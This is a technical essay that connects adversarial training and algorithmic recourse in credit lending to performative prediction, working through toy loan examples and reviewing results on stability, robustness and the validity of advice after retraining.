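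The gradient term that captures how attacks change with the model is zero when the attacker maximises the deployer's own loss within a fixed budget. R(θ₁, θ₂) is the loss of model θ₁ under attacks designed for model θ₂. All these attacks come from the same permitted set, and the attack designed for θ₁ is by definition the most damaging to θ₁. With θ₁ fixed, the loss therefore peaks at θ₂ = θ₁. At a smooth peak the slope is zero, so only the loss term remains in the gradient.

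This is a case of Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967. Mądry and colleagues state its conditions:

- The set of permitted attacks is not empty, is compact (closed and bounded, for attacks described by a list of numbers), and does not depend on the model.
- For every attack, the loss is differentiable in the model's parameters, and this gradient varies continuously with both the parameters and the attack.
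- For the maximum to have an ordinary gradient at θ, a single attack must be the most damaging one there.

A small example shows what happens with other responders. Suppose the model is one number θ, the data is one number z, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For any fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so retraining always sets θ to the latest z. If no one responds to the model, z is 1.

An attacker who can shift z by at most 0.2 sets z = 0.8 whenever θ is positive. Retraining on z = 0.8 gives θ = 0.8, so θ = 0.8 is stable. The performative risk, θ²/2 − 0.8θ, is also lowest at θ = 0.8.

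Now suppose that people respond with z = 1 + 0.2θ. The stable model satisfies θ = 1 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 1.25. The performative risk is θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.2θ) = 0.3θ² − θ, which is lowest at about θ = 1.67. At the stable model, the loss term is zero but the response term is −0.25, so a larger θ would still lower the risk. A deployer that starts at θ = 2 has a risk of −0.8. Small retraining steps first lower the risk to −0.83, then carry θ past the optimum and down to 1.25, where the risk is −0.78, slightly worse than at the start.

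The response term can remain even when the attacker is hostile. Suppose the attacker has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty of 2.5(z − 1)² for shifting z, and maximises the deployer's loss minus this penalty. The best attack is then z = 1 − 0.2θ, which depends on the model.

| Who responds | Value of z | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a budget of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
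| Attacker who pays for each change | 1 − 0.2θ | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| People who raise z as θ rises | 1 + 0.2θ | 1.25 | 1.67 |

An attacker who weighs damage against effort does not choose the most damaging attack available against the current model. The deployer can make attacks less worthwhile by lowering θ below the stable value, but repeated gradient descent does not account for this benefit. Many loan applicants are in a similar position to the attacker, since they spend effort or money to get a loan and do not care about the lender's loss.

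Dong and colleagues give a weaker condition under which small retraining steps still lead to a nearby optimum. It requires that leaving out the response term never push the model in a direction that raises the performative risk. An attacker with a fixed budget always satisfies this condition, because there is no response term. In the example with z = 1 + 0.2θ, the condition holds only when θ is at least 1.67, so nothing stops the model from moving past the optimum.

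### Several equally damaging attacks

Real networks do not quite meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem, because their loss has kinks and a computer finds the worst attack only approximately. Mądry and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses were close together, which suggests that the search rarely misses a much worse attack. The loss on attacked images also fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is approximate, but says adversarial training seems to work well, at least against the kind of change used in training.

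Ties between attacks are a greater problem. Suppose z is 0.1 instead of 1 before the attack, and the attacker can still shift it by 0.2. Against a positive θ the attacker chooses −0.1, and against a negative θ, 0.3. A deployer that retrains fully each time alternates forever between θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.3. The most robust model is θ = 0, which ignores a signal weaker than the attack. At θ = 0 every attack does equal damage, so this model is stable only if the attacks happen to average to z = 0.

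*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that this can happen to linear classifiers. The paper treats training as a game in which the attacker and the model take turns making their best response to each other. With features that are not robust, their responses may never settle, although the game has an equilibrium whose classifier is unique and robust. The paper's alternative is to put a formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimise that directly. In the example, this means minimising θ²/2 − 0.1θ + 0.2|θ|, which gives θ = 0. Repeated gradient descent with shrinking steps also approaches 0, so whether the process settles can depend on the size of the retraining step.

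Ties also invalidate a step in Mądry and colleagues' justification. They claimed that a small enough step against the gradient, calculated at any one of the worst attacks, lowers the loss under attack. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found a counterexample in which such a step raises the loss however small it is. At θ = 0, for instance, z = −0.1 is one of the worst attacks. The step that helps against it makes θ negative, and the attacker can then raise the loss by switching to z = 0.3. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction for the step.

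The damage is limited when the loss is convex in the parameters for every fixed attack. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains, the gradient at any of the worst attacks is then a subgradient, which takes the place of the gradient where the loss has a kink. Methods that follow subgradients with shrinking steps reach the minimum, even though individual steps may increase the loss. Neural network losses lack this convexity.

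### Stable models that are easy to attack

Retraining cannot improve a stable model, but the model's loss under attack may still be high. In the example that starts from z = 1, if the attacker's budget b is below 1, the stable model is θ = 1 − b and its loss under attack is −(1 − b)²/2. This loss is −0.32 when b = 0.2, but when b = 0.9 it is −0.005, hardly better than the loss of 0 from a model that ignores the data.

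Likewise, even if no further training could improve the defended CIFAR-10 network, it would still misclassify more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks trained against strong attacks could end up assigning every image to the same class. Attacks cannot change such a network's output, because it no longer depends on the image.

A robust model may also be unstable. Against the attacker who is penalized for each change, the model at θ = 0.71 has a lower loss under attack than the stable model at θ = 0.83, but retraining would move it to 0.83. The loss under attack is the performative risk for that attacker, so the most robust model is the performatively optimal one. Stability and robustness coincide when the response term is zero and there are no ties, which may be why the survey treats them as parallel.

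### Simulated attacks and attacks seen in use

Repeated gradient descent needs fresh data after every step. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it therefore requires a way to simulate the response with little computation. In adversarial training, the attack algorithm simulates the response, so no real attacker takes part. The algorithm needs the network's gradients, the true labels of the training images, and an assumed limit on how much the attacker can change each image.

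If the simulation is differentiable, a deployer could in principle calculate the response term too, and the survey describes methods that do this to reach the optimal model. These methods would not help against a worst-case attacker with a fixed budget, because the response term is then zero. Kirev and colleagues consider another setting, where predictions change the labels. They show that a deployer who knows how the labels change can get an unbiased estimate of the performative risk from the original data alone, without deploying the model.

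A deployer that instead collects attacks on its deployed model learns what attackers actually do, but they designed those attacks for a model it is about to replace. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, a defended CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0% of images correctly when the attacks were computed for an undefended copy, but only 50.0% when the same method computed them for the defended network itself. A deployer that tests its new model only on last year's attacks would get the higher figure, which overstates how well the model resists attacks designed for it.

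Simulating attacks during training does not help much if the attacks are too weak. The team trained another network of the same type against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, recalculating the attacks as training went on. The network classified 95.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack and none under projected gradient descent. It had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that the one-step method produces.

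### The minus sign in the attack step

The misplaced minus sign in the survey's gradient-based attack step goes back to the source that the survey credits. Dong and colleagues describe people who alter their features "to induce false predictions". In their notation, x is the model's weights, z the features and y the true label, which is 1 or −1. Each adversarial person chooses the features z′ that minimise

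−y⟨x, z′⟩ + (k/2)‖z′ − z‖²

The product y⟨x, z′⟩ is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the model becomes more confident. Minimising its negative makes it larger. The solution is z′ = z + yx/k, which raises the product by ‖x‖²/k and lowers the loss.

With the paper's value of k = 0.4 and a single weight of 1, a person whose label is 1 moves up by 2.5. Features in this example are normally distributed around the label with standard deviation 1, so the model is right about 84% of people who do not move and more than 99.9% of those who do. An equal attack in the opposite direction would reduce accuracy to 7%.

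The survey's formula is an inexact copy of the paper's. In the survey, a step along the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the model's confidence grows, while people in the paper always move by x/k. The paper also lets each person act with a probability that falls as the required change grows. It uses the case as a one-dimensional illustration, not an experiment on real data. The paper's theorems do not depend on the sign, but a benchmark generated from either formula would test methods against helpful users.

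### Attackers who want particular mistakes

Adversarial training assumes an attacker who profits from every error. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that few real opponents are like this. Someone who tampers with road signs may gain a lot if a car reads "stop" as "yield" and little from most other confusions. A seller gains only from errors that make a product look more expensive. The paper keeps the attacker's budget, but the attacker maximizes a utility u(y, ŷ) instead of the deployer's loss. This utility is the attacker's gain when an input with true label y receives the prediction ŷ. If the deployer is unsure of the utility, it trains against the worst one in a set it considers plausible. When that set contains every possible utility, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

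On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, 13 percentage points less than an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 45.5% against an attacker who wanted any error, but averaged 69.9% against attackers who wanted one particular wrong class for each true class. Among these attackers, accuracy ranged from 59.8% against the hardest to 77.3% against the easiest. When they were sorted by difficulty into ten groups, training against the attacker's actual utility raised accuracy by an average of at least 6 points in each group, and by up to 10 points for the easier ones.

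Ehrenberg and colleagues then assumed much less knowledge. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles. One set of attackers wants the model to confuse classes within a category, such as classifying a dog as a cat, and the other wants it to confuse classes from different categories, such as classifying a dog as a truck. The table shows one network design's accuracy against the worst attacker of each kind.

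| Training | No attack | Within a category | Between categories | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against confusions within a category | 78.9% | 52.5% | – | 40.7% |
| Against confusions between categories | 85.1% | – | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

The more focused training did better than adversarial training against the attackers it was meant for, with all three network designs and on a set of road signs. The gains were larger for confusions between categories, which are harder for an attacker to produce. At best, the method prevented about 40% of the attacks that succeeded against an adversarially trained network. It did worse when the deployer misjudged the attacker's aims. Spreading some of the training over other possible attackers reduced this loss, but adversarial training was still better against the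 worst unexpected attacker.

When the attacker has a separate aim, Danskin's theorem also no longer guarantees that the response term is zero. Ehrenberg and colleagues train by alternating gradient steps between the attack and the network, which leaves that term out. Their networks may therefore be closer to stable than to optimal, and a method that accounted for the attacker's reaction might do even better.

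The case for modelling people's aims is stronger for a lender than for an image classifier. Worst-case training would defend the lender against creditworthy applicants who alter their files to be rejected. Hardly anyone does that, and defending against it makes the model less accurate for everyone else.

### Recourse from robust models

Making a model more robust makes recourse harder. If a model gives the same prediction for every input within a distance ε of a rejected applicant's, no change smaller than ε will get her accepted. The defence is meant to have this effect when the change is a forgery. But adversarial training gives every altered input its original label, and while that is right for an altered photograph of a panda, it may be wrong for an applicant who has found a better job.

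Suppose the lender raises its threshold just enough that no applicant below the old boundary can get accepted by moving a straight-line distance of 0.5. The rejected applicant from the earlier sections was 1.13 away from acceptance and is now 1.63 away. She has to raise each of her two features by 1.15 instead of 0.8, or 44% more, even if all her extra income is real.

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured such effects on the German Credit, Adult and COMPAS data. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks with attack budgets from 0 to 0.3, where 0 means ordinary training. They then searched for recourse with four methods: the method of Wachter and colleagues, C-CHVAE, a random search in growing spheres around the person's record, and ROAR, which is designed to find recourse that still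 works after the model changes. For each method they recorded the cost, defined as the straight-line distance between the old and new records, and the validity, defined as the share of new records that got the desired prediction from the same model.

The cost of recourse was always higher for the adversarially trained neural networks than for the ordinary ones, and the difference grew with the budget. Validity fell, and averaged zero for budgets above 0.2. On the Adult data with a budget of 0.3, making the networks deeper or wider changed neither result much.

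The searches had limited computation, so the fall to zero does not prove that no recourse was left. However, a plot of the records around one person showed fewer valid options nearby as the budget grew. Another possible cause is the failure that Mądry and colleagues saw in small networks. If strong attacks obscure the signal in the features, training may produce a model that gives everyone the same prediction. A model that rejects everyone offers no recourse, however much a person changes their features.

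The paper's theorems are weaker evidence than its experiments. They only limit how much more recourse could cost under the ordinary model than under the robust one, so they cannot show that robustness raises the cost. The bound for linear models also carries over an error from a formula in the preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The experiments do not depend on that formula because they involved running the recourse methods themselves.

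Recourse that requires a larger change is not always worse for the applicant. Krishna and colleagues measure distance without asking whether a change would make the person more likely to repay, so they count the loss of an easy way to game the model as harm to the applicant. In experiments by Leemann and colleagues, training against attacks also made recourse less adversarial. A lender would need to know how much of the added distance makes gaming harder and how much makes improvement harder. Krishna and colleagues suggest that users might one day choose to give up some robustness in return for recourse that requires smaller changes, but a lender that uses one model for all its applicants has to make that choice for everyone.

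## Retraining a model after people follow recourse advice

Adversarial training assumes that altering an application doesn't change its true label. Recourse recommendations, by contrast, are "meant to preserve" the relation between features and true label, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues, so that someone who reaches certain figures by following advice is as likely to repay as someone who had those figures all along. Whether the relation holds depends mostly on which features people change. The classifier's performance can suffer even when the relation holds, although Kehrenberg and colleagues say it would not.

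### Advice that survives retraining

König and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju that recourse can stop working when data shift for external reasons, over time or between places. They study a shift that the advice itself causes when many people follow it and apply again, and the deployer retrains on a mixture of their data and older data. Recourse is performatively valid if, for any proportions of this mixture, the best model accepts everyone whom the old model would have accepted after they followed the advice. A performatively stable model meets this condition because retraining leaves it unchanged. Recourse can also be valid when the model changes, as long as the change does not hurt the people who followed the advice.

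In the loan example, suppose every rejected applicant raises only her credit indicator e until she reaches the decision boundary, e = −c. Rejected people with a surplus income of c = −1 all end up at (−1, 1). Half of the people who had those figures all along can repay. The newcomers can repay only if u is at least 1, and for all of them u + v was below 2, since otherwise the lender would have accepted them in the first place. Their chance of repaying is therefore

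P(u ≥ 1 given u + v < 2) = 0.107/0.921 ≈ 11.6%

A refitted model that learns this rejects them. The same happens along the whole boundary, where 25% of the newcomers with c = 0 and 34% of those with c = 1 can repay. The share is always below half because the lender had rejected each of them for having less than an even chance of repaying, and raising e doesn't change anyone's ability to repay.

The best possible retrained model would reject people exactly on the old decision boundary, where those who followed the advice cluster, but still accept people just beyond it. A model fitted to real data is unlikely to make so fine a distinction, and will probably also reject people near the boundary who never followed any advice.

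Now suppose that they all raise their income instead. An applicant's gap e − c equals u + v, and raising c does not change it, because e rises by the same amount. The gap is also all the lender can learn about u from the data, both before and after the change. Given the gap, u follows a bell curve centred on half of it. On the boundary, half the gap equals −c, so half of the time u is at least −c and the applicant can repay. The newcomers are just like the people who were already there, so retraining leaves the boundary where it was and the advice stays valid.

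Performative validity concerns the model, so advice can be performatively valid even if an applicant who follows it will probably be rejected. For example, the applicant who started at c = −1 and e = −0.6 needs an income of −0.2. If u and v take new values before she reapplies, that income gets her over the boundary only about 39% of the time.

### Two ways for advice to undermine itself

König and colleagues first prove a general condition. On the inputs that the old model accepts, the refitted model agrees with it exactly when knowing whether a person acted on advice would not help to predict her true label, once her new features are known. Their main theorem then says what can break this condition if no hidden variable influences several of the others. There are only two possibilities:

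- The advice changes an effect variable, as when everyone raises e.
- The advice depends on an effect variable, because the model uses it to decide whom to reject or the recourse method uses it to choose an action.

The theorem identifies only possible causes of failure. In the loan example, the income advice depends on e because the lender used e to reject people, yet the advice stays valid.

However, this kind of advice can fail even if it tells people to change only a cause. In an example by König and colleagues, a company screens programmers by whether they have a degree and whether they are active on GitHub. Half of the applicants have a degree. Everyone also has a hidden trait, autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.55, or 0.45 if they have a degree. Everyone is active on GitHub except unqualified people without a degree.

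The company accepts people who are at least 50% likely to be qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, of whom 55% are qualified, and rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, whose autonomy is at most 0.55. It advises them to get a degree. The degree really helps those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, who are 18% of the people who follow the advice. But all of them now have the same record as every other graduate. If they make up a fifth of the people with that record, the qualified share is

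0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18% ≈ 47.6%

and the refitted model rejects all graduates, including those who never needed advice. (The paper prints 48.4%, which doesn't match its own formula but leads to the same conclusion.) One newcomer in seven would be enough.

The lack of GitHub activity had revealed low autonomy, and the degree hides it again. The company could avoid this by ignoring GitHub activity. It would then reject everyone without a degree, and 55% of those who followed its advice would be qualified, the same share as among existing graduates. But its accuracy before anyone followed advice would drop from 77.5% to 55%.

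König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice to change only causes is safe even though the model uses effect variables. One is that the hidden influences take new values before people reapply, so what the old record revealed about them no longer matters. This might be more plausible for a patient's daily mood than for a programmer's autonomy. The other is that the hidden influences stay the same and the features reveal the same combination of them before and after the action. The loan example satisfies this condition because e − c always equals u + v. Linear equations with additive noise satisfy it in general, as do many equations with multiplicative noise. The degree example violates it because a graduate's GitHub activity reveals nothing about the hidden influences.

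Their corollary says that without additional assumptions validity "can only be guaranteed for ICR", meaning improvement-focused causal recourse. This is too generous, because one of the method's two versions can fail. The individual version infers a person's hidden influences from her record, and the group version uses average effects. With a target of 50%, the individual version would not recommend the degree, because it would calculate an 18% chance of success. The group version ignores GitHub activity, because the degree influences it, so it would calculate a 55% chance, recommend the degree, and fail in the way just described.

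### How far acceptance fell in simulations

To see how large these effects can be, König and colleagues simulated five artificial settings and one based on college admissions, where the model predicts first-year grades. They generated the college applicants from linear equations fitted to real student records. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and the hidden influences stayed the same when people reapplied.

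The team made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the advice from counterfactual explanations and causal recourse was to change the effect, while the advice from improvement-focused recourse was to change the cause. In each of ten runs, the team computed advice for 5,000 rejected people (1,000 in the college setting) and refitted the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. It then compared the share of other followers that the old and new models accepted. The table gives the change in percentage points.

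| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse, individual version | Causal recourse, group version | Improvement-focused recourse, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Linear with noise, then cubed | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
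| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

The acceptance rates fell because the features no longer predicted the true label as they had before. In the nonlinear setting with added noise, people who had followed a counterfactual explanation were 70 to 100 percentage points less likely to have a favourable true label than people who had the same features originally. Improvement-focused recourse did not change the chance of a favourable label among people with the same features, except in the cubed setting, where its individual version raised that chance by 21 points on average.

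The paper concludes that advice to change effects causes "severe performative invalidity" across all settings, but the nonlinear setting with multiplied noise is an exception. There the relation between features and true label worsened by 12 to 16 points on average, yet two of the three methods lost almost no acceptances, because a shift only matters to applicants if it moves them below the threshold. For causal recourse, the drops in acceptance would be smaller if the costs did not favour changing the effect.

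Even so, König and colleagues seem right to conclude that deployers should recommend only actions that can improve a person's qualification. Otherwise, deployers ask people to spend money or effort on changes that may well not help them once the model is retrained.

### Why accuracy can fall when the relation holds

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) proved in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that recourse harms the performance of the most accurate classifier even when the relation between features and true label is preserved, contrary to the survey's other expectation. Even this classifier errs most often at the decision boundary, where both labels are equally likely. Recourse moves people there from places where its predictions may be right 90% of the time.

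They distinguish a compliant case, in which people who follow advice become as likely to have the favourable label as others with the same features, from a defiant case, in which their chances do not change at all. (They avoid the word "gaming" because people can follow useless advice in good faith.) In the compliant case,

new error rate = old error rate + ½ · P(F) − P(F and a favourable label before acting)

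where F means that a rejected person follows advice to move to the boundary. If all of the lender's rejected applicants raise their income, P(F) is 1/2, and a sixth of them could have repaid anyway. The error rate becomes 1/6 + 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/3, which is the drop in accuracy from 83% to 67% found earlier for this advice. In the defiant case it rises to 1/2, as it did when everyone raised only the credit indicator.

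The result extends to classifiers that are good but not optimal. In the compliant case, if the chance of a favourable label on the model's boundary is within ε of 50%, the error rate rises whenever at least a share ½ + ε of the people who follow the advice had the unfavourable label to begin with. With a bad classifier, recourse can lower the error rate instead. Fokkema and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to two nested circles of data points, which no straight boundary can separate, and recourse reduced its error rate from 52% to 36%. Moving people to the misplaced boundary put many of them in the inner circle, where the favourable label was more likely.

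Real data don't show what label a person would have after changing their features, so the team set aside much of the data to train a separate model that estimated the probability of each label, and sampled the new labels from it. On census data, with the recourse method of Wachter and colleagues, the error rates of five neural networks rose from 16% to between 27% and 38%. The error rate of gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, fell from 15% to 5%. On a credit data set with few unfavourable labels, the estimates were too noisy to support a conclusion.

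Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking, but they base this largely on accuracy. Of every 100 applicants in the loan example, the lender originally approves 50, of whom 42 repay and 8 default. Once everyone it rejected has raised her income to the boundary, it approves all 100, of whom 67 repay and 33 default. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the 25 extra repayments and 25 extra defaults cancel out, and the lender makes the same profit as before. Its accuracy still falls, because a correct refusal counts as a success even though it earns nothing. A stricter lender's profit would also stay the same, as long as its threshold is the point at which it breaks even. The change does affect borrowers, since 25 more of them have a loan they can repay and 25 more have one they can't. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their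 conclusions might change if users and deployers had different losses.

A deployer that expects to give advice can also adjust its model in advance. Suppose applicants can raise their income enough to add up to 0.5 to their score, and do so whenever it gets them a loan. With the threshold at 0, advice lowers accuracy from 83% to 81%. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.5, it lends to exactly the people it would have accepted at 0 without advice. But those who started between 0 and 0.5, about 16% of all applicants, must first earn more, which raises their chance of repaying to 76% and overall accuracy to 85%. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this strategy lowers the error rate whenever the extra effort makes the accepted people more likely to have the favourable label. In the defiant case, it only restores the original error rate, as it did against cosmetic changes. In both cases, everyone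 the lender would have rejected without advice is still rejected.

### Causal recourse as performative prediction

König and colleagues consider refitting the model once. Avasarala and colleagues ask what happens if the deployer gives new advice after every refit and people keep following it. They treat this as performative prediction, in which the advice and its causal effects determine the distribution map.

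Their deployer predicts a numerical true label y, such as repayment capacity, with a linear score w·x, and recommends to each person the action that maximises her score minus her cost. The cost of an action a is aᵀCa/κ, where the matrix C says which features are hard to change and κ is the response strength: the larger κ is, the cheaper every action becomes. A matrix G_x describes how a change in one feature spreads to the others, and a vector G_y describes its effect on the true label. The recommended action is then

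a = (κ/2) · C⁻¹G_x w

In the loan example, with equal costs for both features and both weights at 1/2, people raise their income by κ/2 and their credit indicator directly by κ/4. The rise in income also lifts the indicator, so their scores go up by 5κ/8. Their repayment capacity goes up by only κ/2, and the remaining κ/8 of the score increase is gaming.

The team shows that this distribution map has sensitivity κΛ/2, where Λ = ‖C⁻¹‖(‖G_x‖² + ‖G_x‖‖G_y‖) is larger when actions are cheap and when their effects spread widely. The general convergence theorem then applies. In the version for models trained on samples, repeated retraining reaches a stable model with high probability if

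κ < γ/(βΛ)

where β and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity of the loss. Under further mild conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one, at a distance of at most about κLΛ/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes.

Avasarala and colleagues tested this on two data sets. One is semi-synthetic, with seven features such as education, income and savings, generated from a causal model that Karimi and colleagues used. The other contains the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed into six features. On the semi-synthetic data, full retraining settled quickly when the strength κ was small but never settled when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds at every κ they tried. The stable models came close to the best ones found by random search, and their advantage over a model that ignores people's responses grew with κ.

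The theory covers almost none of this. With constants estimated from the experiments, it guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 10⁻⁸. At that strength, an applicant in the loan example would raise her income by five billionths of a standard deviation. The team attributes the gap to the smoothness constant, which has to hold in the worst case anywhere in the data. So the condition correctly shows that easy actions and strong causal effects make retraining less stable, but a lender can't use it to determine whether its own retraining will converge.

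Retraining is also easier in this setting than in most lending. The formula for the action does not contain x, so everyone changes their features by the same amount, including people with excellent scores, and nobody gathers at a threshold. If the deployer fitted a constant term along with the weights, using squared loss, this uniform shift would change only the constant, and retraining would settle within two rounds at any κ. The model in the paper has no constant term, so the shift changes its weights instead.

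The Taiwanese labels also need some caution because they are probabilities that a logistic regression estimated from the same features, not actual defaults. The paper describes them as probabilities of default, yet its applicants try to raise their scores. Unless the team reversed the sign, those applicants are trying to look more likely to default.

### Limited places and several lenders

All of this assumes that the lender can accept everyone who qualifies. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) considers deployers with a fixed number of places, such as a university or a lender with limited funds. The scoring model and the relation between features and true label stay the same, but the deployer always accepts the top-scoring share of applicants, so the threshold rises when rejected people improve.

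Suppose the lender can fund only half of its applicants, and its threshold is still 0. If all the rejected applicants raise their incomes until their scores are exactly 0, they still rank below everyone the lender originally accepted, and none of them gets a loan. If the lender told them to aim for 0.6 instead, they would overtake the 19% of applicants who started between 0 and 0.6. Those applicants would lose their loans, and a lottery for the freed places would give each originally rejected applicant about a 38% chance.

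Jabbari designed an algorithm that selects whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, accounting for the later rise in the threshold. It weighs the average effort of the rejected people against their chance of acceptance, and excludes targets that would take more than a fixed amount of effort. Tests on four real and two synthetic data sets confirmed that aiming for the old threshold takes effort but achieves little more than doing nothing.

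Individual targets achieved the highest acceptance rates but pushed people close to the limit of their budgets. A single higher target for everyone often gave a better trade-off between acceptance rate and cost. In one test on Californian income data, a larger budget raised the acceptance rate under individual targets from 9.6% to 51.4%, at an average cost of 1.11. A common target achieved about the same rate at an average cost of 0.61.

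The algorithm also gives no advice to people whose effort would probably be wasted. On one synthetic data set, this cut the average cost from 0.223 to 0.148 and lowered the acceptance rate only from 14.4% to 13.9%. But withholding advice can be unfair. Among rejected people in the Adult data who could have reached the old threshold, the algorithm advised 84% of the men and 67% of the women. Acceptance rose by 23 percentage points among rejected men and 11 among rejected women. Jabbari notes that fairness was not part of the objective.

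Here the applicants compete for one deployer's places, but several deployers can also affect each other's data. If one lender advises people to raise their credit indicators, those indicators become less informative to a second lender that uses the same credit files, although it gave no advice and may not know why its model has got worse. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe research on performative prediction with several deployers, though not on recourse. Repeated retraining settles under conditions much like those for a single deployer when each deployer has its own applicants but every deployer's model influences all the applicants. If the deployers share one population, retraining can also become chaotic. A 2026 paper by Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, which Jabbari cites as closely related, is closer to the lending case because it matches people who seek recourse to several providers with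 limited capacity.

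## What the common framing clarifies and what it hides

When one lender's advice makes credit files less informative to another, the second lender can't identify the problem from any single application. It has to examine how the applicant population has changed, and why. Researchers developed performative prediction to study such questions, which is the main reason to describe attacks and recourse in its terms. But this description leaves out much of what distinguishes an attack from advice.

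### What the framing adds

Definitions that compare an input with an altered copy, such as Freiesleben's, leave out what happens when the deployer collects the altered copies and retrains. They therefore cannot explain how advising programmers to get a degree could lead a company to reject graduates who never needed the advice. A distribution map can explain this because it covers both the advised programmers and those graduates.

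However, the standard map assumes that the environment reacts to each model "as if it were the first model deployed", as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it. Suppose a lender adopts a strict threshold, applicants find better jobs to meet it, and the lender then returns to its old threshold. Under the standard map, their incomes fall to what they would have been without the strict threshold. This is wrong for recourse, because people keep their better jobs, though it may be right for attackers, who can compute a new attack for each new model. The survey describes extensions in which the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model, and retraining still converges under similar conditions.

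The framing also lets one ask whether the relation between features and true label stays the same after the change, a question that groups cases differently from the usual division between attacks and recourse. Altering photographs, as in the panda example, changes which pictures the network receives but not the correct label for any of them, because what a picture shows depends only on the picture. Good recourse advice, such as raising income in the loan example, also preserves the relation. Forging a payslip breaks it, and so does following advice to open pointless accounts.

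This distinction matters for retraining, because a flexible enough model can in principle fit both the old and the new data if the relation between features and labels stays the same, but not if it changes. Statisticians drew the distinction long before performative prediction, and no one can tell from a distribution map which kind of change has occurred without knowing the new labels. The framing adds that the deployer's own model caused the change, so the deployer can try to anticipate it.

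A third argument is that methods could move from one field to the other. Vorobeychik complains that a 2021 paper by Levanon and Rosenfeld on training classifiers against strategic applicants never mentions adversarial training, the standard tool for almost the same problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues hope that attacks such as DeepFool will provide more realistic distribution maps.

But a method developed for one problem may rest on assumptions that don't hold for the other. Adversarial training assumes an attacker who maximises the deployer's loss, which few loan applicants do. DeepFool requires the model's gradients, which few people could compute unaided. Vorobeychik's complaint also does not use distribution maps, since a shared search problem is reason enough to exchange methods. The performative framing is needed for results about repeated retraining, such as the convergence condition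 that Avasarala and colleagues derived for recourse.

### A framework that covers almost everything

We learn little about adversarial attacks or recourse from the fact that both fit the performative prediction framework, because formally every predictive model does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if the distribution map is constant, its sensitivity is zero and the problem is ordinary machine learning. They also conjecture that any significant prediction about society is performative to some degree.

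In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues partly concede this. Election forecasts fit the framework too, because voters may react to them, and a forecaster could model those reactions to make the forecast more accurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against doing so, arguing that a forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters. They ask whether researchers could define the field to cover almost only those problems for which its methods are the best choice.

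Performative prediction might not be a useful framing for adversarial attacks and recourse. Adversarial training already handles the worst-case attacker without it. A lender whose recourse advice undermines its own model might do better to change the advice than to estimate how people respond to it.

The framing's breadth may do no harm if the theory can measure differences among the cases it covers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review one such measure, performative power, the largest average change in users' data that a firm could cause through any action open to it. In the loan example, if a lender's advice leads every rejected applicant to raise her income to the decision boundary, income changes by an average of 0.49 standard deviations across all applicants. The lender's performative power over income is therefore at least 0.49. In a simple economic model, a monopolist has the most performative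 power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none.

This measure records how far people move, but not in which direction. It can therefore distinguish a dominant lender from a small one, but it doesn't show whether either one helps or harms people.

### Whose loss counts

Performative risk is the deployer's expected loss, so it excludes costs that fall only on applicants. Suppose each applicant must pay £50 to raise her credit indicator, and new fees then increase this to £5,000. If everyone still thinks the loan is worth it, the lender receives the same data and its performative risk does not change.

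Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge a related gap in ordinary supervised learning, where the usual loss counts the money a lender loses on a default but not the impoverishment of the borrower. Take an applicant who follows advice that brings her to the lender's decision boundary, where she has a 50% chance of repaying. A lender that earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default breaks even on average. If a repaid loan is worth 1 to the applicant and a default is worth −2, she loses 0.5 on average, in addition to the effort of following the advice.

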